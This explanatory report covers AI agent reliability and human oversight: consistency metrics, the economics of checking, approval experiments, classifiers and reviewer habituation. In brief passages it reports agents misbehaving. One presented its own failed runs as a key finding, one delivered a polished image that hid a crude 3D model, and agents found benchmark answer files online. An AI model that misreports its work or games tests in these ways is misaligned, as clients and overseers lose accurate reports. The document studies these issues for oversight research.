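# Reliability and performance in AI agent systems, from assistants to supervised teams of agents

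## What are the levels of autonomy, and what do reliability and performance mean?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, calls a tool such as a database or a payment system, reads the result and decides what to do next. The term has no settled definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* but declined to choose among the competing definitions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition that covers any AI system with tools for taking actions. Agents differ from chatbots because they can act. An agent with access to a payment system can send money to the wrong customer directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm once a person follows it.

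How often that happens depends on the model and on the arrangement, meaning who acts, who checks, and when they check. Four arrangements are common, and each trades speed, cost and success rate against the chance that an error gets through and the harm it does.

### Four arrangements for one task

Suppose a retailer has 200 refund requests waiting. Handling each one means verifying the customer's identity, looking up the order, applying the refund policy, paying the right amount and sending a confirmation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, contains a similar sample task, in which the agent has to verify identity, process a refund of no more than 100, send the confirmation and close the ticket, all within ten turns.

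In assistive use, the agent reads the requests and drafts replies and a list of amounts. Nothing takes effect until an employee has checked the drafts, corrected them and made the payments.

Under human-approved delegation, the agent acts in the employee's place. It fills in each payment order, and the payment system holds the order until the employee approves it. The employee may instead approve a plan once at the start, such as refunding everything returned within 30 days and refusing the rest. This takes far less time but leaves the individual payments unchecked.

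Under bounded autonomy, the agent pays refunds without asking, within limits the retailer has set in advance. For example, it may pay no refund above $100 and no more than $5,000 in a day, and it may access only the order and payment systems. Software enforces these limits when the agent acts. A refund of $180 triggers an escalation, in which the agent stops and hands the decision to a person. People can review the other refunds afterward in the logs.

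In a supervisor-worker system, one agent, the supervisor (also called the orchestrator or manager), divides the 200 requests among, say, four worker agents and combines their results into one batch. The supervisor may check the workers' results, and a person may check the supervisor.

### The user's role

Scales of autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme companies can use to sort their own agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. It adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Staufer and colleagues use the same five levels and included only products at the second level or above in their index.

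Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which designers mean an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Each level therefore takes its name from what the user does. Applied to the refunds, the five roles look like this:

| User's role | Who plans | What the user does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Works through the requests, asking the agent for order summaries or draft replies | Owns the whole workflow |
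| Collaborator | Both | Divides the requests with the agent and edits its plan directly | Can take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent, with feedback | Answers questions about the policy and asks for changes to the plan | Sends messages or pauses the agent, but may have no way to take over |
| Approver | The agent | Supplies a missing password, signs off on consequential payments | Approves or rejects |
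| Observer | The agent | Reads the activity log | Has an emergency off-switch and nothing else |

In assistive use, the employee is an operator, or a collaborator if the employee and the agent divide up the drafting. Human-approved delegation only partly matches Feng and colleagues' approver role, in which the agent contacts the person only when it meets an obstacle or is about to do something consequential. An employee who signs off on each payment fits that role, but one who must also approve every database lookup does not, because Feng and colleagues count an agent that consults its user before each action as having low autonomy, however capable it is. An employee who reviews the plan and asks for changes is closer to a consultant. Under bounded autonomy, people can be approvers or observers. If the $180 refund goes to a person for a decision, that person is an approver. If the software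 refuses the payment and the agent moves on, people can only observe.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that the choice among these roles is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do, so a strong agent can work under close supervision while a weak one runs unattended on a simple task. To illustrate this, they describe how an agent would behave at each of the five levels with the same model, tools, computer and user request. Autonomy is also separate from the range of actions an agent can take. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs in the background all day is still highly autonomous. In the levels Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, by contrast, autonomy rises with the generality of the system, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks.

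Usage data partly support the separation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off, so the same product can work with different amounts of autonomy. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and that this share rose with experience, passing 40% by 750 sessions. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which capability alone would not explain.

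An agent's capability still limits which levels of autonomy a designer can sensibly choose. Feng and colleagues propose assigning a level with a test that starts with no user involvement and adds more until the agent reaches a required success rate, so a weaker agent ends up at a lower level. The designer can sensibly choose that level or a lower one.

The table has no row for supervisor-worker systems because the term describes how many agents there are and who coordinates them, not how much a person is involved. The retailer's supervisor could submit every payment for approval, only the large ones, or none. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) makes the same distinction for software engineers, with one axis for how far a single agent goes on its own and another for the number of agents and their coordination. But it then combines both axes into a single list of six levels with a manager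 agent at the top, which makes systems with more agents look more autonomous. Four workers that need a clerk's approval for every payment have less autonomy than one agent that pays without approval.

The five roles can still describe such a system, because Feng and colleagues allow a "user" to be another agent. The supervisor is then the workers' user, and each link has its own role. For example, an employee might only observe the supervisor, while the supervisor approves each worker's payments. Some combinations work badly. Feng and colleagues point out that in a system made up only of agents that wait for an operator, nobody assigns the work. Fully autonomous agents may communicate so little with one another that people struggle to steer or debug the system.

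### Performance, errors and failures

Performance means how often a system succeeds, how fast it works, how much it produces, and how much money it spends or how many tokens it uses (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). When measuring success, Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. A refund can be checked in the payment ledger.

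An error is a wrong belief, plan or state during a run, and a failure is a wrong final result. For example, an agent makes an error if it misreads a purchase date and concludes that the order is too old for a refund. The error leads to a failure if the agent turns the customer away, but not if it reopens the order record and corrects the date before replying. A check before the result takes effect can keep an error from causing a failure.

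An agent can produce the correct result in an unacceptable way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe an airline agent that changes a booking for its rightful owner but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered the booking reference. The result is correct, but the next caller might have guessed the reference. For the same reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result.

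### Four dimensions of reliability

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents because people disagree about what counts as a failure, possible requests are open-ended, and the surrounding software and data keep changing. They looked instead at what aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries measure in practice, and found four recurring concerns.

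Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. An agent that grants a refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two is inconsistent in its outcome. Rabanser and colleagues also apply the term to the path the agent takes and the resources it uses, since a request that uses 1,000 tokens one day and 50,000 the next is hard to budget for. More consistency is not always better, since a brainstorming tool that returns the same ideas every time has little use.

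Robustness is how well an agent maintains its performance when conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in a new order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The measure is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions, capped at 1.

Predictability is how well people can tell in advance when the agent will fail, usually from the confidence it reports. It has two parts. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating well. If it is right on 90% of refunds and reports 90% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect,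 but a clerk can't tell from its confidence which refunds to check.

Safety, in the narrow sense that Rabanser and colleagues give it, means bounded harm: when the agent breaks a rule, how bad are the consequences? They compute it as

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation),

with severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The multiplication hides a good deal. An agent that breaks a rule on 2% of tasks, always with low severity, scores 0.995. So does an agent that breaks a rule on 0.5% of tasks, always with high severity, and few retailers would be indifferent between them. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages elsewhere cannot mask rare disasters. The worst cases deserve a separate look even within the safety score, since most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic,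 as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes.

All four dimensions can vary while the success rate stays the same. (At a success rate of 100% consistency would follow automatically, but current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks.)

### Two agents that both score 90%

Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the remaining 10%. Both score about 90% on an ordinary benchmark, which runs each task once and averages the results.

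A measure called pass^k distinguishes the two agents. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced it as the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding on all k is p^k. A succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, so its pass^5 is 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59. B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^5 is 0.90.

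Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that one has to compute the power for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall score of 0.90 to the fifth power instead gives 0.59 for both agents, which is right for A but far too low for B.

In a real test, the evaluator doesn't know p and has only a count of successes. With c successes in n attempts, the τ-bench estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Seven successes in eight attempts give a pass^5 of 21/56, or 0.375. Raising 7/8 to the fifth power instead gives 0.51, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states that any such figure predicts new attempts only if attempts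 at a task are independent and the agent's configuration stays fixed.

The second measure is outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues define as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks. It equals 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time on every task. Agent A gets (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. Agent B gets 1 because its result on each task is the same every time. An agent that failed at everything would also get 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

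In the refund task, each agent gets about 20 of the 200 requests wrong. A's mistakes fall on different requests every time, so a clerk has to check all 200 to find them. B always gets the same requests wrong. If those are, for example, orders that customers paid for partly with a gift card, the retailer can send those 20 orders to a clerk and let B handle the other 180 alone. The clerk then does a tenth of the work, and no wrong refunds go out.

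All of this depends on somebody knowing which tasks an agent tends to fail, and a single run does not reveal them. A second run on the same requests helps, because B fails the same 20 again while only about two of A's failures recur. Until the retailer knows which tasks those are, B is in one respect worse than A, because retrying does not help it. In five attempts, A succeeds at least once with probability 0.99999, while B stays at 0.90. Retries are useful only where someone notices the failure and can undo it, and money sent to the wrong customer may not come back.

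Repeated test runs also reduce the uncertainty in A's score but not in B's. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in a benchmark score into noise between runs and differences between tasks. With 100 randomly drawn tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 3 percentage points for both agents. Running each task five times cuts A's standard error to about 1.3 points. B's stays at 3 points because its score depends entirely on how many of its weak tasks are in the sample, so only testing more tasks would reduce the error.

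How much the difference between A and B matters depends on the arrangement. In assistive use, a clerk reads all 200 drafts anyway and can correct whichever of A's 20 scattered mistakes they spot. Under bounded autonomy, those mistakes that fall within the spending limits go straight to customers. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

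## How reliable is a single agent when a person checks its work?

When a person checks an agent's work, the number of errors that remain depends on how often the agent is wrong and how many of its mistakes the person catches. Checking also takes time, so using an agent that is usually right can still be slower than doing the work by hand.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the most detailed measurements of the agent's own reliability. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One of their two benchmarks was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that most people can answer but that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because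 an earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times. Where the model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero. To test the agents under changed conditions, they had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. In other runs, the test software injected tool and login faults with a probability of 20%, or changed the names and formats of tools and data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model searched the logs for rules the agent had broken.

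Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for the study, lists the scores. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Same outcome on each attempt | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Same types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
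| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Success despite tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Success despite rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that success rates rose a great deal over 24 months of model releases, while reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Part of this gap comes from how overall reliability is scored. It is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and even the weakest agent, which failed five tasks in six, scores 0.69 because it fails consistently and handles faults well. A score that starts so high has little room to rise, so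 the separate dimensions are more informative.

Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low across all models. An early version of the paper understated consistency because an error in the formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five attempts disagreed at all. The corrected scores imply that two attempts at the same task end differently about 8% of the time for the most consistent agent and 28% of the time for the least consistent one. Agents vary more in the order of their actions than in the types of action they choose. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

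The most accurate agent in the study is closer to agent B in the previous section, which always fails on the same tasks, than to agent A, which fails at random. The same arithmetic shows that about three quarters of its failures recur on a second attempt, so running a request twice and comparing the answers would expose only about a quarter of its mistakes.

**Robustness.** Most agents handled tool faults and changed data formats with almost no loss in performance. Rewording the instruction hurt performance more, which is odd because a typo should be less of an obstacle than a broken tool.

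**Predictability.** Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Agents have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Rabanser and colleagues measure this ability as the chance that an agent has higher confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent scores 0.54. A clerk who used that agent's confidence to decide which refunds to check would do little better than picking them at random.

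**Safety.** The newest models break far fewer rules, and most of their remaining violations are of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund.

These results have limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and on each benchmark, each model ran in only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). The study used 26 τ-bench tasks, so a success rate of 80% has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. The language model that looked for violations makes mistakes, and running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Before the final version, the researchers also had to close several loopholes that let agents find the GAIA answers, including copies of the answer file on public websites.

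### When checking saves time

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability requirements should rise with autonomy because an agent can be less reliable when a person checks its work. A coding assistant that gives a different suggestion each time is annoying but not dangerous, because a programmer decides what to keep. The researchers think this is why such assistants spread so widely despite their faults.

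The argument assumes that the person can check cheaply and well. Let w be the time a person needs to do the task by hand, v the time needed to check the agent's output, and p the probability that the output is right. The person always spends v. With probability 1 − p the output is wrong, and the person throws it away and does the task by hand, which takes another w. The expected time is v + (1 − p)w, and this is less than w when

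v < p × w.

Suppose a refund takes six minutes by hand and two minutes to check, and the agent is right 90% of the time. The expected time per refund is 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6 minutes, so the 200 refunds take under nine hours of a clerk's time instead of 20. If the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, checking takes as long as doing the work by hand (v = w), and assistance never saves time, however good the agent is.

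Time spent writing instructions or waiting for the agent also counts toward v. People often repair a bad draft instead of discarding it. If a repair takes time r, the condition becomes v + (1 − p)r < w. A repair can take seconds, as when someone changes one wrong amount in a payment order, but r can also exceed w, as when someone spends an hour trying to fix a draft and then starts over.

### When the check is imperfect

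So far the person has caught every error. Suppose instead that they catch a share c of the wrong outputs, and that each one they miss costs L, in the same units of time. The expected cost per task is then

v + (1 − p)c × w + (1 − p)(1 − c) × L,

and assistance pays when

v < pw + (1 − p)(1 − c)(w − L).

Each missed error saves the person the time w that redoing the task would have taken, but causes a loss L later. Undoing a mistake usually takes longer than the task did, so a missed error is normally a net loss. A trial that measures only speed will make careless checkers look productive, because it counts the time saved but not the later loss.

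If the clerk catches 70% of wrong refunds, about six of the 200 still go out wrong. If each of those takes an hour to sort out, the average time per refund rises from 2.6 minutes to 4.2, which is still less than the six minutes it takes by hand. The agent stops saving time once a wrong refund takes more than about two hours to sort out. This assumes that the clerk makes no mistakes when working by hand. If the clerk gets 1% of refunds wrong by hand, the threshold is about three hours.

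Checkers also reject correct work. When the agent is right nine times in ten, even a modest rate of false alarms causes a lot of needless rework. A clerk who redoes 10% of the correct refunds spends more time on those than on the real errors they catch.

The same quantities determine whether to check at all. Compared with sending everything out unchecked, a check pays when

v < (1 − p)c(L − w).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 3.8 minutes, so the two-minute check is worthwhile. If the agent improves to 99%, the right-hand side falls to 0.4 minutes, and reviewing every refund takes more time than it saves unless a wrong refund wastes about five hours or more. As agents improve, the case for checking everything comes to depend on the most damaging errors. It also depends on c staying high when errors are rare, and people often fail to notice even dangerous actions.

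### Trials of people working with AI

Experiments from before agents became widespread suggested that people check AI work imperfectly. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to outperform both the person and the AI alone when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the formulas above, since a person who knows less than the system overrules correct answers and lets wrong ones pass.

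These experiments mostly tested systems that gave a recommendation, and they measured accuracy more than time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It gave 16 experienced programmers a total of 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

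The programmers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated. If p is 0.44, prompting, waiting and checking must take less than 44% of w, the time the task would take by hand, for the AI to save time. That is hard when programmers know a project so well that w is small. The trial is therefore most informative about experts working on projects they know well with the tools of early 2025.

In a follow-up with a weaker design, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR estimated that programmers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the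 tasks on which they most wanted it. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to later tools, but the follow-up doesn't show how large the gain has become.

In a trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group was not significantly faster, and it scored 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to review an agent's code. The quiz came soon after a single short exercise, so it is uncertain how long the effect lasts.

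### How often current agents produce acceptable work

For paid work, p has risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. It contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% less than eight months later, achieved by Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

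Under the rule v < pw, a client has 15 minutes to check an agent's work on a project that would take a freelancer ten hours, if the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time. At a 41.3% success rate, the client has just over four hours. Long projects may benefit most. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates do not fall as the human working time rises, so the time available for checking grows with the length of the project. The index does not measure whether checking also takes proportionally longer.

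An agent's work can be hard to check. In one of the projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A client who looked only at the image would have accepted it, because detecting the fake required opening the 3D file in the right software.

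Automated checkers had the same trouble. The Center for AI Safety built a judge from a frontier agent and tuned it until its verdicts on older models matched the human average. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. An agent can still be useful as a critic before a person sees the work. In the newer tests, a second agent reviewed each deliverable and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center reports that this improved results.

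Epoch AI, a research group, ran a similar test on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong (2026) reported the second round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

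These percentages measure the share of criteria met, not p. A result that meets 82% of the criteria still needs work, so by the employee standard p was zero on every task. The agents could save time only if checking and repairing a draft took less time than writing one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that would have been time-consuming to find. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader could not have found the mistake from the write-up alone and would have had to check the experiment's settings.

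Using an agent can already be the better choice when its output is easy to judge. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

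## Do people catch errors when they approve an agent's actions?

Under human-approved delegation, the agent does the work, and a person's approval may be the last check before an action takes effect. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, 86% approved a command they should have refused. People push back more on plans and can investigate finished work more closely, but they still miss many errors in both.

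### What the person sees

A person can approve each of an agent's actions, its plan, or its finished work. In the refund task, an employee who approves actions sees one payment order at a time, with a name, an amount and an account. The order doesn't show whether the agent read the purchase date correctly. An employee who approves the plan sees the rule the agent will follow but not the difficult cases that will come up. An employee who reviews the finished batch can compare all 200 results with the order records, but this prevents harm only if the system holds the payments until the review ends. Programmers usually have such a hold, because a coding agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that joins the shared code only once someone accepts it.

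Individual actions can be hard to judge, even for an expert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists problems with user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so the user had too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

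Many products ask for more than one kind of approval. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system for agents that use a web browser, lets people edit the plan, asks them to approve irreversible actions and gives them a final summary to check (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Developers also set up controls in advance and watch agents as they work, according to Dhanorkar's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). People who are careful with one of these checks may not be careful with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have little evidence on whether people who check an agent's code thoroughly are as careful with its permission requests.

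### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people catch dangerous commands when they approve an agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions on these commands with those of its permission classifier, a model that reviews each proposed action in place of a person.

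The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The classifier caught 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
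| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either the person or the classifier refused would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier catches alone. People added so little partly because they caught few commands, and partly because they tended to refuse the same ones as the classifier. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If they had refused both groups at the same rate, they would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six.

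People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands that came later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also include more of those who clicked quickly from the start.

A careful programmer at work might do better than these testers, who had little reason to protect a test environment that held none of their own code. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it doesn't report how often the testers and the classifier refused safe commands. Those figures matter because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the unsafe ones. Still, these weaknesses would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

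The result compares the classifier with people who click through prompts, so it is weaker evidence about people who read each one. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the classifier, Anthropic concedes that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

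### Approval in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they have stopped reading the prompts, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The experiment is more informative because reviewers should always have rejected the planted command.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of the individual actions. Users plausibly read plans more closely, because a plan explains in ordinary language what the agent will do and they may see only one for dozens of action prompts. But people reject plans for reasons other than errors. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, seven of the 12 participants used the planning stage to add their own preferences. Anthropic has not published a test with planted errors in plans, so we don't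 know what share of bad plans users catch.

Many users avoid the action prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without a classifier, these users' agents would often act with no check at all.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of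 those with the classifier. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag, as well as on how many harmful ones occur. If each arrangement produced 63 harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 2,625 with the classifier, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the amount of harm was the same. Users also chose their own settings, and those who work on production systems may prefer to approve actions by hand, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes. This comparison supports the same conclusion as the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence.

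### Do experienced users stop paying attention?

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that more experienced Claude Code users are more likely to auto-approve all of the agent's actions, but also interrupt it more often. Full auto-approval grew with experience from about 20% of sessions to over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Newcomers approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

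The same data also fit a loss of vigilance. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the product's default at the time pushed newcomers toward approving each action. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had enough help to continue alone. The study did not measure how many errors passed without an interruption, which we would need to know to tell whether experienced users monitor well.

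Some people deliberately supervise agents less closely. One software practitioner quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent too closely turned them from "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI".

People who review agents' finished code also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people over about seven months. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects and months, approval rates for pull requests written by people fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient toward everyone. The agents' pull requests did not get shorter either.

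Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely. This argument isn't decisive, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which they attribute mostly to longer queues, but they did not measure how long reviewers spent reading.

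### Automation complacency

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in pilots and other operators of automated systems. Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. A related problem is automation bias, in which people follow a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the system did not alert them. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. A programmer who answers an agent's permission prompts while doing other work is dividing their attention in the way that allows complacency.

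In pooled results from 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, more automation was associated with better performance while the system worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was associated with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over, with a correlation of −0.34. No middle level of automation improved performance in normal operation without worsening it after a failure.

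The trade-off was stronger in the six experiments that compared systems that only analyze information with systems that also select an action. The correlations were 0.68 and −0.90, although six experiments are too few to establish the size of the effect. People who choose the action themselves seem to understand the situation better when something fails. Under human-approved delegation, the agent chooses the action and the person only has to approve it. But taking over from a failed autopilot is a different task from refusing a bad command, so these figures can't predict how many bad commands people will approve.

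### Plans can look right and still go wrong

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested plan review with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. People improved the results by repairing flawed plans and fixing errors during execution, but in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. It did not help them judge when to trust the outcome, and the researchers suspect this was because wrong plans looked plausible. The agents were older than today's, so the study is better evidence of how people judge a plan than of how often current plans are wrong.

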